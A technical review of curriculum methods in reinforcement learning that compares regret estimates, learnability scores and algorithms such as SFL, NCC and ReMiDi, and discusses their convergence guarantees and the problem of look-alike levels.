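Both scores make sense when the predictions are accurate. Suppose the reward in a maze is 1 for success and 0 for failure, there is no discounting, λ is 1, and only the first step is scored. If the agent solves the maze with probability p and V correctly predicts p, PVL averages p(1−p). Once the agent has solved the maze at least once, MaxMC is 1−p, which is the true regret if a perfect agent would always succeed.

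But a robot that sees only a few cells can't tell at the first step which maze it is in. If it solves 80% of mazes overall, its value function may predict 0.8 for all of them. The scores then change as follows:

| Solve rate on this maze | True regret | PVL, accurate V | PVL, V = 0.8 | MaxMC, accurate V | MaxMC, V = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
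| 0%, but solvable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

With the poor prediction, PVL ranks a mastered maze above a half-mastered one, and MaxMC scores them the same. Predictions should improve as the agent sees more of the maze, which should make the error smaller over a whole episode. The last row shows that even when V is accurate, neither score identifies a solvable maze that the agent always fails.

### What the stand-ins select

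Rutherford and colleagues compared the scores with solve rates for a trained agent in JaxNav, their simulator for robots with laser range sensors. They took the best agent from their PLR runs and collected 2,500 random levels, divided evenly into ten bins by solve rate. They then ran the agent on each level again, for 512 steps in ten parallel copies, and averaged the scores.

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, p(1−p), and correlated slightly with the solve rate, p. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the robot had mastered often scored as high as levels it solved about half the time. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that these stand-ins for regret track success instead. They suspect that the value function is the cause, since the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

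That test used one agent in one simulator, and the correlations were small. The contents of the level buffers are stronger evidence. These are averages over training, from three runs per method:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean solve rate | Median solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
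| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Chosen by learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

The agents had already mastered most of the levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers. By this measure, those levels were hardly more useful than randomly drawn ones, and the 50 top-scoring levels were no better than the rest.

Regret worked well when Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it. They scored levels by 1−p and sampled only solvable ones, where 1−p is close to the true regret. This was the only approach that matched their best method on both the worst-case levels and a hand-designed test set, which suggests that the theory is sound and the estimates are the problem. The same score did badly when the team included unsolvable levels, because it gives an impossible maze the maximum of 1 when the true regret is 0. That failure comes from the approximation, but it means that 1−p is only useful to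 someone who can check whether a level is solvable.

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) still uses PVL, one of the older stand-ins for regret, to decide which parts of a graph of increasingly hard levels should get more training.

### Why p(1−p)?

Learnability avoids the value function altogether. It needs only the solve rate:

| Solve rate p | Learnability p(1−p) | Situation |
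|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no success to learn from |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | much to gain, but successes are rare |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | frequent successes and much to gain |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | frequent successes, but little to gain |
| 1 | 0 | nothing left to gain |

Rutherford and colleagues give three reasons for the formula. First, multiplying the chance of success, p, by the room for improvement, 1−p, gives a rough expected improvement. Second, Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues, who proposed the score in 2023, showed for two simple learning settings that picking the level with the highest p(1−p) gives the largest expected improvement at each training step. Third, if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the outcome is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p), so the score measures how inconsistent the agent is.

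These reasons don't prove that 50% is the best solve rate for a deep network in a large level space. Rutherford and colleagues tried other curves, all of them zero at p = 0 and p = 1. In JaxNav, a curve that peaked at a solve rate of 60% did best, and one that peaked at 99% did badly. A curve that approximates regret did about as well as p(1−p) in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules and goals. The researchers also tried giving the same score to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. This did worse than p(1−p) but beat all the older UED methods in both environments. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out the levels that the agent always or never solves.

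### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues built their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), around this score. It works as follows, with the default settings in brackets:

1. Draw a large batch of random levels (5,000).
2. Run the current policy on each one for a fixed number of steps (2,000), without training, and record its solve rate.
3. Calculate p(1−p) for each level and keep the highest-scoring ones in a buffer (1,000).
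4. Train the policy with PPO, drawing part of each batch at random from the buffer (half) and the rest from new random levels.
5. After a number of updates (50), empty the buffer and start again with the improved policy.

SFL doesn't need PLR's allowance for stale scores because it rebuilds its buffer so often. In JaxNav, SFL performed better with a buffer of only 100 levels and no random levels in training.

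They tested SFL in four domains, with five or ten runs per method:

- **JaxNav with one robot.** SFL's agents did better than those from PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation over a wide range of worst-case percentages, though the average success over all levels was similar.
- **JaxNav with four robots.** SFL adds up p(1−p) over the robots. It had the highest success rates on hand-designed and random maps, while the older UED methods did no better than domain randomisation.
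- **Minigrid mazes.** Most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst-case ones. With at most 30 walls instead of 60, the difference disappeared.
- **XLand-Minigrid.** SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation on both the worst-case tasks and the average. PLR drifted towards easier tasks during training.

Replacing MaxMC with learnability as the score improved both PLR and ACCEL, so the choice of score matters apart from the rest of the procedure. The full SFL method was still better than either.

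SFL needs a lot of simulation to estimate solve rates. In single-robot JaxNav, it uses 10 million steps to choose levels for every 6.6 million steps of training. This was practical because the simulators run thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor and the scoring runs need no gradient calculations. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with ACCEL, and SFL trained for slightly fewer updates to compensate. With four robots, the team did not adjust for time, and SFL took about 25 hours while ACCEL took 18, so that comparison favours SFL. In a later experiment by Monette and colleagues in XLand-Minigrid, SFL took more than nine hours and PLR less than three. With a slow simulator, the scoring runs could take up most of the computing time.

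SFL is also restricted to deterministic tasks with two outcomes. If a coin flip decides success in a maze, SFL can keep choosing that maze forever, as DiCode can. If a level can end with a return of 3, 17 or 40, there is no solve rate to calculate. SFL also depends on random search, as PLR does.

### Levels without a clear success or failure

The variance interpretation suggests a way to handle graded returns, which is to choose the levels where returns vary most. Monette and colleagues found that this doesn't work by itself, because in several environments returns also vary a lot on levels where the agent does very badly. Their *generalised learnability* score corrects for this:

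s(π, λ) = σ_λ · 𝒩(μ_λ | μ, σ²)

The agent's returns on level λ have mean μ_λ and standard deviation σ_λ. The second factor is the height of a bell curve at μ_λ, where the curve's centre μ and variance σ² are the mean and variance of these average returns over all levels in the buffer. A level with an average return near μ keeps most of its score. At 2σ from μ, the curve is only about 14% as high as at its centre, so even a level with twice the usual variation in returns gets a low score.

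In Craftax, the dungeon game from the DiCode experiments, agents trained with this score did better than agents trained with PLR and MaxMC. The result was similar whether the team used the score in SFL or in their own algorithm, NCC, which learns a probability for each level in the buffer. NCC's large lead in XLand-Minigrid also came from scoring by learnability, since NCC did much less well there with PVL.

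In Minigrid, however, where the team could calculate exact regret, NCC with exact regret did much better on the worst-case mazes than any other method, including NCC with learnability. So the levels an agent learns from fastest may not be the ones that make it most robust.

The bell curve also assumes that a return near the buffer's average means intermediate difficulty. If the agent has mastered most levels in the buffer, the average is close to the maximum, and the score may favour those it has almost mastered. The score may also be biased towards levels with a wide range of rewards, though Monette and colleagues did not find this to be a problem. Random outcomes remain a problem because the score can't separate the agent's inconsistency from luck in the environment.

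### Looking for the moment when things went wrong

A solve rate reduces a whole episode to success or failure. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes maximised negative advantage (MNA), a score that uses every step. The paper argues that PVL favours levels where the agent did better than expected, although the agent is more likely to do worse than expected on a hard level. MaxMC needs at least one good attempt, which is rare on the hardest levels.

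The idea behind MNA is that an agent in a deterministic environment could always return to the most promising situation it reached. Write

Bₜ(k) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(k−1) rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γ^k V(sₜ₊ₖ)

for the return from step t as the agent would estimate it k steps later. The regret estimate over n steps is the best of these estimates minus the last one:

Gₜ(n) = max over k from 0 to n of Bₜ(k), minus Bₜ(n)

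MNA = Ĉ · (1/T) Σₜ (1−λ) Σₙ λⁿ Gₜ(n)

The weights λⁿ blend short and long windows. Ĉ is 1 if the agent has ever solved the level and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot's predicted return is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.8 when it sees a key, and falls to 0.1 after it walks past the key into a dead end. Over these two steps, ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the robot then fails, PVL gives the episode a score of 0.

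MNA still relies on the value function, so an overestimate anywhere along the route inflates the score. The factor Ĉ excludes impossible levels, but it also excludes solvable levels that the agent has never solved.

The same paper introduces a level generator, DEGen, that builds the maze while the agent walks through it. Whenever unbuilt cells come into the agent's five-by-five view, DEGen fills them in before the agent moves again. PAIRED's adversary gets one reward for a whole maze, but DEGen gets a reward after each batch of cells, based on the agent's next few steps. It also doesn't generate parts of the maze that the agent never sees.

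The experiments added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes the robot can ignore both, but in the test mazes it has to fetch the key. Another set of tests used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto storage squares. These are average solve rates over eight runs, with a dash where the paper reports no result:

| Method | Plain mazes | Key mazes, trained on 13×13 | Trained on 17×17 | Trained on 21×21 | Sokoban |
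|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | – | – | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | – | – | 2% |
| PLR, PVL | 75% | 3% | – | – | 13% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | – | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | – | – | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | – | – | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% | 49% |

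A bad score can make training much less effective than choosing levels at random. In the key mazes, PLR with PVL solved 3% of the mazes, compared with 52% for random training, and changing only the score to MNA raised this to 84%. SFL's result there was modest, and it failed almost completely in Sokoban. The paper suggests that the final outcome of an episode may provide too little information when a few unusual levels require a new skill.

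In Sokoban, however, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the others are hard, so a score that favors the hardest levels may be less useful there. DEGen's advantage is mainly in the largest mazes. On 17×17 levels it tied with PLR using MNA, and it takes about four times as long to train. The generator also needs information about which settings affect what the agent is about to see, which is simple to provide in a grid but much harder for a robot with a camera.

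### Measuring the learning itself

All these scores try to predict whether a level will be useful. An alternative is to train on it and see what changes. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measure how far one update moves the weights w of the policy network:

S = (1/α) ‖w_new − w_old‖²

where α is the step size. The method runs the policy on a random level, makes a trial update, records the score and then discards the update. It replays high-scoring levels in much the same way as PLR.

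The formula comes from approximating the return J as linear near the current weights. If the update follows the gradient, w_new − w_old = α∇J. The expected gain is the dot product of the gradient and this change, which equals ‖w_new − w_old‖²/α. A larger change in the weights therefore means a larger improvement, at least when the step is small and the gradient is accurate.

Neither condition can safely be assumed in practice, and Yuan and colleagues present the derivation only as motivation. PPO makes several passes over the same data and limits the size of its updates. A gradient estimated from a few episodes also contains noise, which makes the update larger without improving the policy. A maze whose outcome depends on a coin flip could therefore keep a high score.

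Even so, PACE did well in the tests. Its agents solved 83% of attempts on 12 mazes, against 70% for PLR, the best alternative, and 65% for ACCEL. On 20 Craftax worlds, its average return was 31.2. Domain randomisation came second with 27.7, ahead of PLR and ACCEL. But Yuan and colleagues did not compare PACE with SFL or MNA. They also used the same mazes and worlds to choose their settings, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

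Learning progress, an older measure, is based on performance instead of weights. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes it as the change in an agent's performance on a task over a period of training. The usual version takes the absolute value, so tasks the agent is forgetting also get priority. SHED's teacher used a related measure, improvement on a fixed set of evaluation levels.

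Unlike p(1−p), learning progress correctly gives a coin-flip maze a score of about zero, because the agent never gets better at it. But measuring learning progress takes many attempts. If a solve rate rises from 50% to 55%, and the teacher measures it with 100 attempts before and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, larger than the improvement. Yuan and colleagues make this objection to a score called marginal benefit, which compares returns just before and after an update. Repeating the measurement for thousands of levels would take a great deal of compute.

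### Choosing problems for language models

Researchers now also use solve rates to select training problems for language models. The model writes several answers to a question, usually in mathematics, and a program marks each one right or wrong. A question takes the place of a level, and the two-outcome condition holds automatically. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) has the model try each candidate question eight times, then trains it on the questions with the highest p(1−p). In five combinations of training algorithm and dataset, this matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and raised final accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the extra attempts made each step up to about a quarter slower in the paper's reported timings.

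They also prove, under some assumptions about the gradients, that the improvement from one small update can't exceed p(1−p) times another factor. This is only an upper bound, so a question with high learnability may still improve the model little. The result doesn't apply to GRPO, a popular algorithm that divides each reward signal by its standard deviation, which cancels the dependence on p(1−p). GRPO had the smallest speed-up of the five.

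Even with GRPO, a question is useless if all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because the algorithm learns from differences within the group. *ThinkPrior* (2026) therefore defines learnability as the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, which is 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G for G answers and a solve rate of p. With eight answers, this is 99% at a solve rate of 50% and 34% at 5% or 95%. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only questions of intermediate difficulty, and *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that gradients become mostly noise when solve rates approach 0% or 100%. To avoid generating answers to questions it would then discard, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate from the question alone how much the model's results will vary.

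## Does training reach the policy that the theory promises?

The guarantees for PAIRED and robust PLR hold only at an equilibrium, and neither proof shows that training reaches one. In 2020, one reviewer of Dennis and colleagues' paper complained that it did not analyse the learning dynamics between the two students, and another asked how often the antagonist and the adversary coordinate in the way the theorem assumes. Monette and colleagues argue that a game between neural networks is unlikely to reach a Nash equilibrium. They designed an algorithm called NCC (nonconvex-concave) and proved a weaker kind of convergence for it.

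### Why neural networks may never settle

In Dennis and colleagues' proof, the agent chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies. The players can randomise over their options, so the expected regret is linear in each player's probabilities. For such games, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists and that it doesn't matter who moves first. The theorem also covers games that are convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, which roughly means that neither player can get stuck at a point that is only locally the best.

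Averaging the network weights of two policies is different from choosing between the policies at random. Suppose one set of weights steers a robot left around a pillar and another steers it right. A robot that picks one of the two sets at random always gets past, but a robot that uses their average may drive straight into the pillar. The agent's problem is therefore nonconvex in its weights, and when the teacher is also a neural network, its problem is nonconcave for the same reason.

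If the players did reach a Nash equilibrium, the agent would still have a minimax regret policy, since that step of the argument doesn't need convexity. But there may be no equilibrium to reach. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give a very simple example:

f(x, y) = sin(x + y)

Suppose the agent chooses x to minimise f and the teacher chooses y to maximise it. For any x, the teacher can raise f to 1, and for any y, the agent can lower it to −1, so at least one of them can always improve its result by changing its choice. They could reach an equilibrium by randomising, because drawing x uniformly from a full cycle gives an average of 0 against every y. However, a UED algorithm normally trains one set of weights for the agent, not a distribution over many.

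Even when an equilibrium exists, ordinary training can miss it. In the game f(x, y) = xy, the equilibrium is at (0, 0). If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as at the start. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) notes that equal step sizes can lead to endless cycles or divergence.

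A better general-purpose algorithm is unlikely to solve this. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding even an approximate *local* solution is PPAD-hard when the problem is nonconvex for one player and nonconcave for the other. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and no efficient algorithm is known for its hardest members. A minimisation algorithm can make steady progress by lowering a single function, but here there is no single function that both players improve. The result concerns worst cases, so PAIRED could still succeed in a maze, but any proof of convergence has to use some special structure in the problem.

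### A teacher made of probabilities

NCC gets that structure by replacing the neural teacher with a list of probabilities. It starts with a finite set of N levels, and the teacher's only decision is a vector y, where yᵢ is the probability of training on level i. With x for the agent's weights and s for the score, the game is

min_x max_y f(x, y), where f(x, y) = Σᵢ yᵢ s(πₓ, λᵢ) + αH(y)

and H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

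The first term of f is the average score under the teacher's distribution, and the second is an entropy bonus with weight α.

Without the bonus, the teacher would put everything on the highest-scoring level. If two levels scored 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change in the agent could reverse their order and move the whole distribution from one to the other. With the bonus, the teacher's best response is

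yᵢ = exp(sᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/α)

For three levels with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, this gives:

| Entropy weight | Level scoring 0.8 | Level scoring 0.4 | Level scoring 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| α = 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

At α = 0.2, the levels scoring 0.50 and 0.49 would get about 51% and 49% of the probability, so swapping their scores would hardly change the distribution. Chung and colleagues' diffusion method targets the same distribution, with ω = 1/α, but has to approximate it with neural networks.

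The bonus also makes the teacher's problem strongly concave, meaning that f curves downwards in y by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The second derivative with respect to yᵢ is −α/yᵢ, which is never above −α because no probability exceeds 1. The teacher therefore has exactly one best response, and simple uphill steps lead to it.

### Two learning rates

The agent and the teacher update at the same time:

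x ← x − η_x F̂

y ← 𝒫(y + η_y Ĝ)

F̂ and Ĝ are the gradients of f with respect to x and y, estimated from sampled episodes. 𝒫 moves the result to the nearest valid probability distribution. In the three-level example, if the teacher starts with equal probabilities and η_y is 0.1, its first step changes them to (0.37, 0.33, 0.30).

The teacher's learning rate η_y has to be much larger than the agent's rate η_x. The value of the game when the teacher responds perfectly is Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y). If the agent changes slowly, the teacher's best response also changes slowly, so the teacher can stay close to it. Each step by the agent is then approximately a downhill step on Φ, which gives training a single function to lower that a game between two neural networks otherwise lacks. Lin and colleagues proved that this works when the problem is nonconvex for one player and strongly concave for the other,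 and the ratio of η_y to η_x is large enough.

### The convergence theorem

Monette and colleagues show that NCC meets the conditions of Lin and colleagues' theorem under some assumptions. The level set and the episode length must be finite, and rewards must be bounded. The policy must change smoothly with its weights and give every action some minimum probability. Every level must keep a small minimum probability. The score must be regret or negative return, so that the teacher loses whatever the agent gains.

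In words, the theorem states that for any tolerance ε, suitable learning rates and enough episodes per update will lead NCC to visit a policy x\* where the slope of Φ is below ε. In symbols,

‖∇Φ(x\*)‖ < ε within O( ℓ³Δ/(α²ε²) + ℓ³/(αε²) ) updates,

when η_x = Θ(α²/ℓ³), η_y = Θ(1/ℓ) and the number of episodes per level is M = Θ(max{1, σ²ℓ/(αε²)}).

O and Θ omit constant factors. Δ is the difference between Φ's starting value and its minimum, ℓ bounds how quickly the gradient of f can change, and σ² bounds the noise in the gradient estimates. Monette and colleagues print ε⁴ in the second term, but Lin and colleagues' theorem has ε² in both terms. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many updates, with four times as many episodes in each.

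The bound is too loose to use for planning a training run. The formula for ℓ contains the square of the maximum episode length, so doubling that length can multiply the number of updates by 64 and require a learning rate 64 times smaller.

Once training has found x\*, the teacher's best response y\* is easy to compute. Together they form an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium:

‖∇ₓf(x\*, y\*)‖ ≤ ε and ⟨∇_y f(x\*, y\*), y − y\*⟩ ≤ ε for every allowed y within a distance of 1 from y\*

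Neither player can gain more than a little by following its gradient. In a full Nash equilibrium, neither could gain from any change of strategy, however large. The distinction hardly matters for NCC's teacher, because its problem is strongly concave, so any local maximum is also the global one. The agent, however, may still have a much better policy elsewhere in its policy space.

### What the theorem leaves open

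A small slope can mean that the agent has found an excellent policy, or that it is stuck on a plateau. Suppose a robot almost never reaches the goal, and small changes to its weights barely affect its return. The slope is then close to zero, so the robot can satisfy the theorem despite being useless. Dennis and colleagues' guarantee of success on every solvable level requires a policy that minimises the largest regret, and NCC's theorem does not provide one. As Lin and colleagues point out, finding the global minimum of Φ is NP-hard in general.

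Even a global minimum would only approximate minimax regret, because of the entropy bonus. In the three-level example, the largest score is 0.8, but Φ is 0.83 at α = 0.2 and 1.57 at α = 1. With N levels, the bonus can be as large as α log N. Monette and colleagues used 4,000 levels and α = 0.032 when they trained with regret in Minigrid mazes, where returns run from 0 to 1. The bonus can then reach about 0.27, so the largest regret at the global minimum could exceed the minimax value by up to that much. A smaller α would lower this limit but slow the guaranteed convergence.

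The theorem also guarantees only that some policy visited during training, the best iterate, meets the tolerance. That policy may not be the last one, which a developer would normally keep. Lin and colleagues' algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the run, though they note that in practice people stop when the learning curve levels off. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the last iterate to future work.

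The theorem covers only levels in the chosen set. An agent could have low regret on 4,000 mazes because it has memorised them, and Cobbe and colleagues found noticeable overfitting with training sets of that size. Only testing can show whether the agent can handle a new maze.

### Departures in the experiments

Monette and colleagues relaxed most of the theorem's conditions to get better results:

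| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | a fixed set | a changing buffer in two of the three environments |
| Agent's update | one plain gradient step | PPO with an adaptive optimiser |
| Score | regret or negative return | also learnability and positive value loss |
| Entropy weight | constant and above zero | zero in XLand-Minigrid, decreasing in Craftax |

Changing the buffer changes Φ, so the agent is no longer descending a single fixed function. In XLand-Minigrid, the algorithm scored 8,192 new levels at every iteration and kept the best 4,000 from the old and new levels combined, so in principle it could replace the whole buffer in one iteration.

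The proof assumes training with REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO and gives gradient estimates that are correct on average. It also assumes only one pass over each batch of data, whereas the Craftax runs used four.

When the teacher maximises learnability, the agent can gain without the teacher losing. If the agent's solve rate p on a level rises from 20% to 50%, its regret falls, but the level's learnability, p(1−p), rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Both players benefit, so the game is no longer the zero-sum one in the proof. The same is true of generalised learnability, the version for graded returns.

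Setting α to zero removes strong concavity. Lin and colleagues also have a theorem for that case, but its bound grows with 1/ε⁸ when the gradients are noisy. The theorem also wouldn't cover the XLand-Minigrid runs, because their buffer changes and they use the learnability score.

On their project page, Monette and colleagues describe the practical method as "not even provably convergent". None of the methods they compared it with has a convergence guarantee either. Monette (2025) adds in *On Unsupervised Environment Design* that ranking levels may prevent PLR's teacher from converging. A tiny change in two levels' scores can swap their ranks and abruptly change their probabilities. NCC's entropy bonus prevents such jumps.

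### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments compared NCC with PLR, SFL and domain randomisation, using ten training runs per method in each environment.

In Minigrid, Monette and colleagues report better average performance for NCC on held-out mazes after training in the 60-wall setting, although the methods' learning curves overlapped heavily. The CVaR test separated the methods more clearly, with the exact-regret version of NCC well ahead. PLR used MaxMC rather than exact regret in this comparison, but the team had found that exact regret did not improve PLR. This suggests that NCC benefits from how it uses regret as well as from having the exact value.

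NCC had its largest lead in average solve rate on XLand-Minigrid, and the worst-case results were similar. It achieved this lead with learnability scores, a changing buffer and no entropy bonus, all of which violate the theorem's assumptions.

On Craftax, NCC and SFL did about equally well with the generalised learnability score, so the score seems to explain most of the gain over PLR. A fixed buffer worked better than a changing one, probably because random Craftax worlds are already useful for training. The test worlds came from the same distribution as these random worlds.

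NCC evaluates the agent on every level in the buffer at each iteration, which in Minigrid meant scoring 4,000 levels to train on 256. A Craftax run took about 5.6 hours with NCC and generalised learnability, compared with 4.5 hours for SFL and 3.4 for PLR. Monette warns that so much evaluation may be impractical in slower simulators. Gilewicz and colleagues' benchmark of fourteen methods on walking robots did not include NCC, so it provides no direct evidence of how NCC performs there.

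The experiment closest to the theorem is a Minigrid run with a fixed set of levels, exact regret and plain gradient steps. It remained competitive with the older methods. But the experiments measured how often agents solved mazes, not whether the slope of Φ had become small. So we can't tell from them whether training reached the kind of policy that the theorem describes, or whether reaching it is what made the agents robust.

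## When is a policy with the smallest worst-case regret still a bad policy?

Even if training converges to a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, the agent may fail in mazes it could easily have learned to solve, or drive as though half of all roads were icy. Both problems arise when the agent can't observe something that determines which action is best.

### Levels that look the same but need opposite actions

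A single unsolvable level does no harm to regret-based training, since its regret is zero. Pairs of levels like the two identical doors cause trouble because no single policy can solve both. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that such levels can dominate training.

Their main example is a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. The goal is on the left in some levels and on the right in others, and the agent can't see it. The right turn pays 1 and the wrong one −1. A policy made for one particular level earns 1 there, while a coin flip averages 0, so the coin flip has a regret of 1 on both levels. No policy can do better on both at once. Now add three ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise:

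| Robot | Regret, T-maze with goal on the left | Regret, T-maze with goal on the right | Regret in each ordinary maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin at the junction, fails every ordinary maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Flips a coin at the junction, solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always turns left, solves every ordinary maze | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first two robots are equally good by the minimax regret criterion. Training won't turn the first into the second, because a teacher that maximises regret shows each T-maze half the time and never shows an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

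An identity in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates the useful part of regret from the useless part. For a policy π and a distribution of levels Λ,

G(π; Λ) = [max_π′ V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)] + min_π′ G(π′; Λ)

where G is the expected regret and V the expected return. The bracket is the amount by which the agent falls short of the best single policy for those levels, and the last term is the irreducible regret. For the first robot, the T-mazes have a shortfall of 0 and an irreducible regret of 1, while the ordinary mazes have a shortfall of 0.9 and no irreducible regret. The teacher should look for the shortfall, but it maximises the sum.

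Levels that look alike to the agent are harmless if the same action is best in all of them. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that the regret of a decision can be zero exactly when one action is best in every situation that fits what the agent has seen. For example, a robot doesn't need to know which of two corridors it is in if it should walk forward in both.

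Other ways of choosing levels don't reliably avoid the problem. A coin-flipping robot solves a T-maze half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability. The regret estimate in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* excludes levels that the agent has never solved, but that doesn't rule out T-mazes, since this robot sometimes solves them. The entropy bonus that Monette and colleagues give their teacher ensures that every level can still be chosen, though some may come up very rarely. With the weight they used in mazes, α = 0.032, each T-maze would be about 23 times as likely to come up as an ordinary maze that the robot always fails. Once the robot solved the ordinary maze half the time, the ratio would be about 29 million.

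### Improving everything else

Beukman and colleagues' solution is to leave the policy alone wherever the worst levels might be involved and improve it everywhere else. Their definition uses histories, meaning the sequence of observations and actions so far in an episode. A history is realisable under a policy π and a set of levels Θ′ if π can produce it on some level in Θ′. The refined game under π and Θ′ then has these rules:

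- The agent must act as π does on every realisable history, and may act differently on any other.
- The adversary may choose only levels outside Θ′.
- The adversary still receives the agent's regret as its payoff.

The construction starts with an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game and collects the levels its adversary proposes in a set Θ′. It then repeatedly solves the refined game and adds the new adversary's levels to Θ′. When Θ′ contains every level, the result is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP) policy.

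In the example, the ordinary game fixes the robot's behavior at the junction as a coin flip. The robot can still change what it does in ordinary mazes, because they look different from T-mazes. The next adversary can choose only ordinary mazes, and the robot's regret on them falls from 0.9 to 0.

A BLP policy is still a minimax regret policy. On the levels in Θ′, the agent acts as before, so its regret stays the same. On the other levels, it could have kept its old policy, so its largest regret there cannot rise. The largest regret over all levels therefore cannot rise, and it was already as small as possible.

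Beukman and colleagues show that applying minimax regret afresh at every point in an episode can ruin the guarantee. In their example, an agent has to bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after a signal that is right 99% of the time. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average in either level, so its regret is only $2. But if it applies minimax regret after seeing the signal, it bets at random to protect itself against both levels, since both are still possible. It then wins nothing on average and has a regret of $100. The refined game avoids this by fixing the agent's behaviour on earlier histories. As a result, the agent may not reach the lowest possible regret on a remaining level if that level starts out looking like one of the worst ones.

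### ReMiDi and its results

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) turns this definition into an algorithm:

1. Train a policy and an adversary until they reach equilibrium.
2. Store both, and fix the policy's behaviour on all histories that can occur on the adversary's levels.
3. Start a new policy and a new adversary, and train them only on the parts of episodes that differ from those histories.
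4. Combine the policies, so that the agent follows a stored policy wherever one applies and the newest policy elsewhere.
5. Repeat until the adversaries have covered every level.

The experiments used a simpler version built on robust PLR. Each adversary was a buffer of high-regret levels that the algorithm used for a fixed number of iterations, and the maze experiments had four buffers. ReMiDi rejected a new level if the agent's observations there completely matched those from a level in an earlier buffer. It trained one network across all the buffers, so the agent could in principle forget what it learned from earlier ones. Checking for matching histories is easy in a deterministic simulator. If the simulator has random events, a developer would have to treat the random seed as part of the level or train a model to estimate which histories are possible.

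Beukman and colleagues gave the methods exact regret wherever they could calculate it, so errors in estimating regret can't explain most of the results. In the simplest test, the agent made a single choice on each of six levels, which formed three look-alike pairs. The lowest achievable regret was 1 for one pair and 0.175 for each of the others, but a policy can have regret of up to 1 on every pair and still satisfy minimax regret. Ordinary regret training reached the optimum only on the worst pair, while ReMiDi reached it on all three. When every level looked different to the agent, ordinary regret training reached zero regret on all of them.

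In the maze experiment, half of the random levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR was soon training almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi's agents did better. In another version, some levels blanked out the agent's observations. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on those levels, yet its agents still solved many of the test mazes, so stagnation isn't always disastrous.

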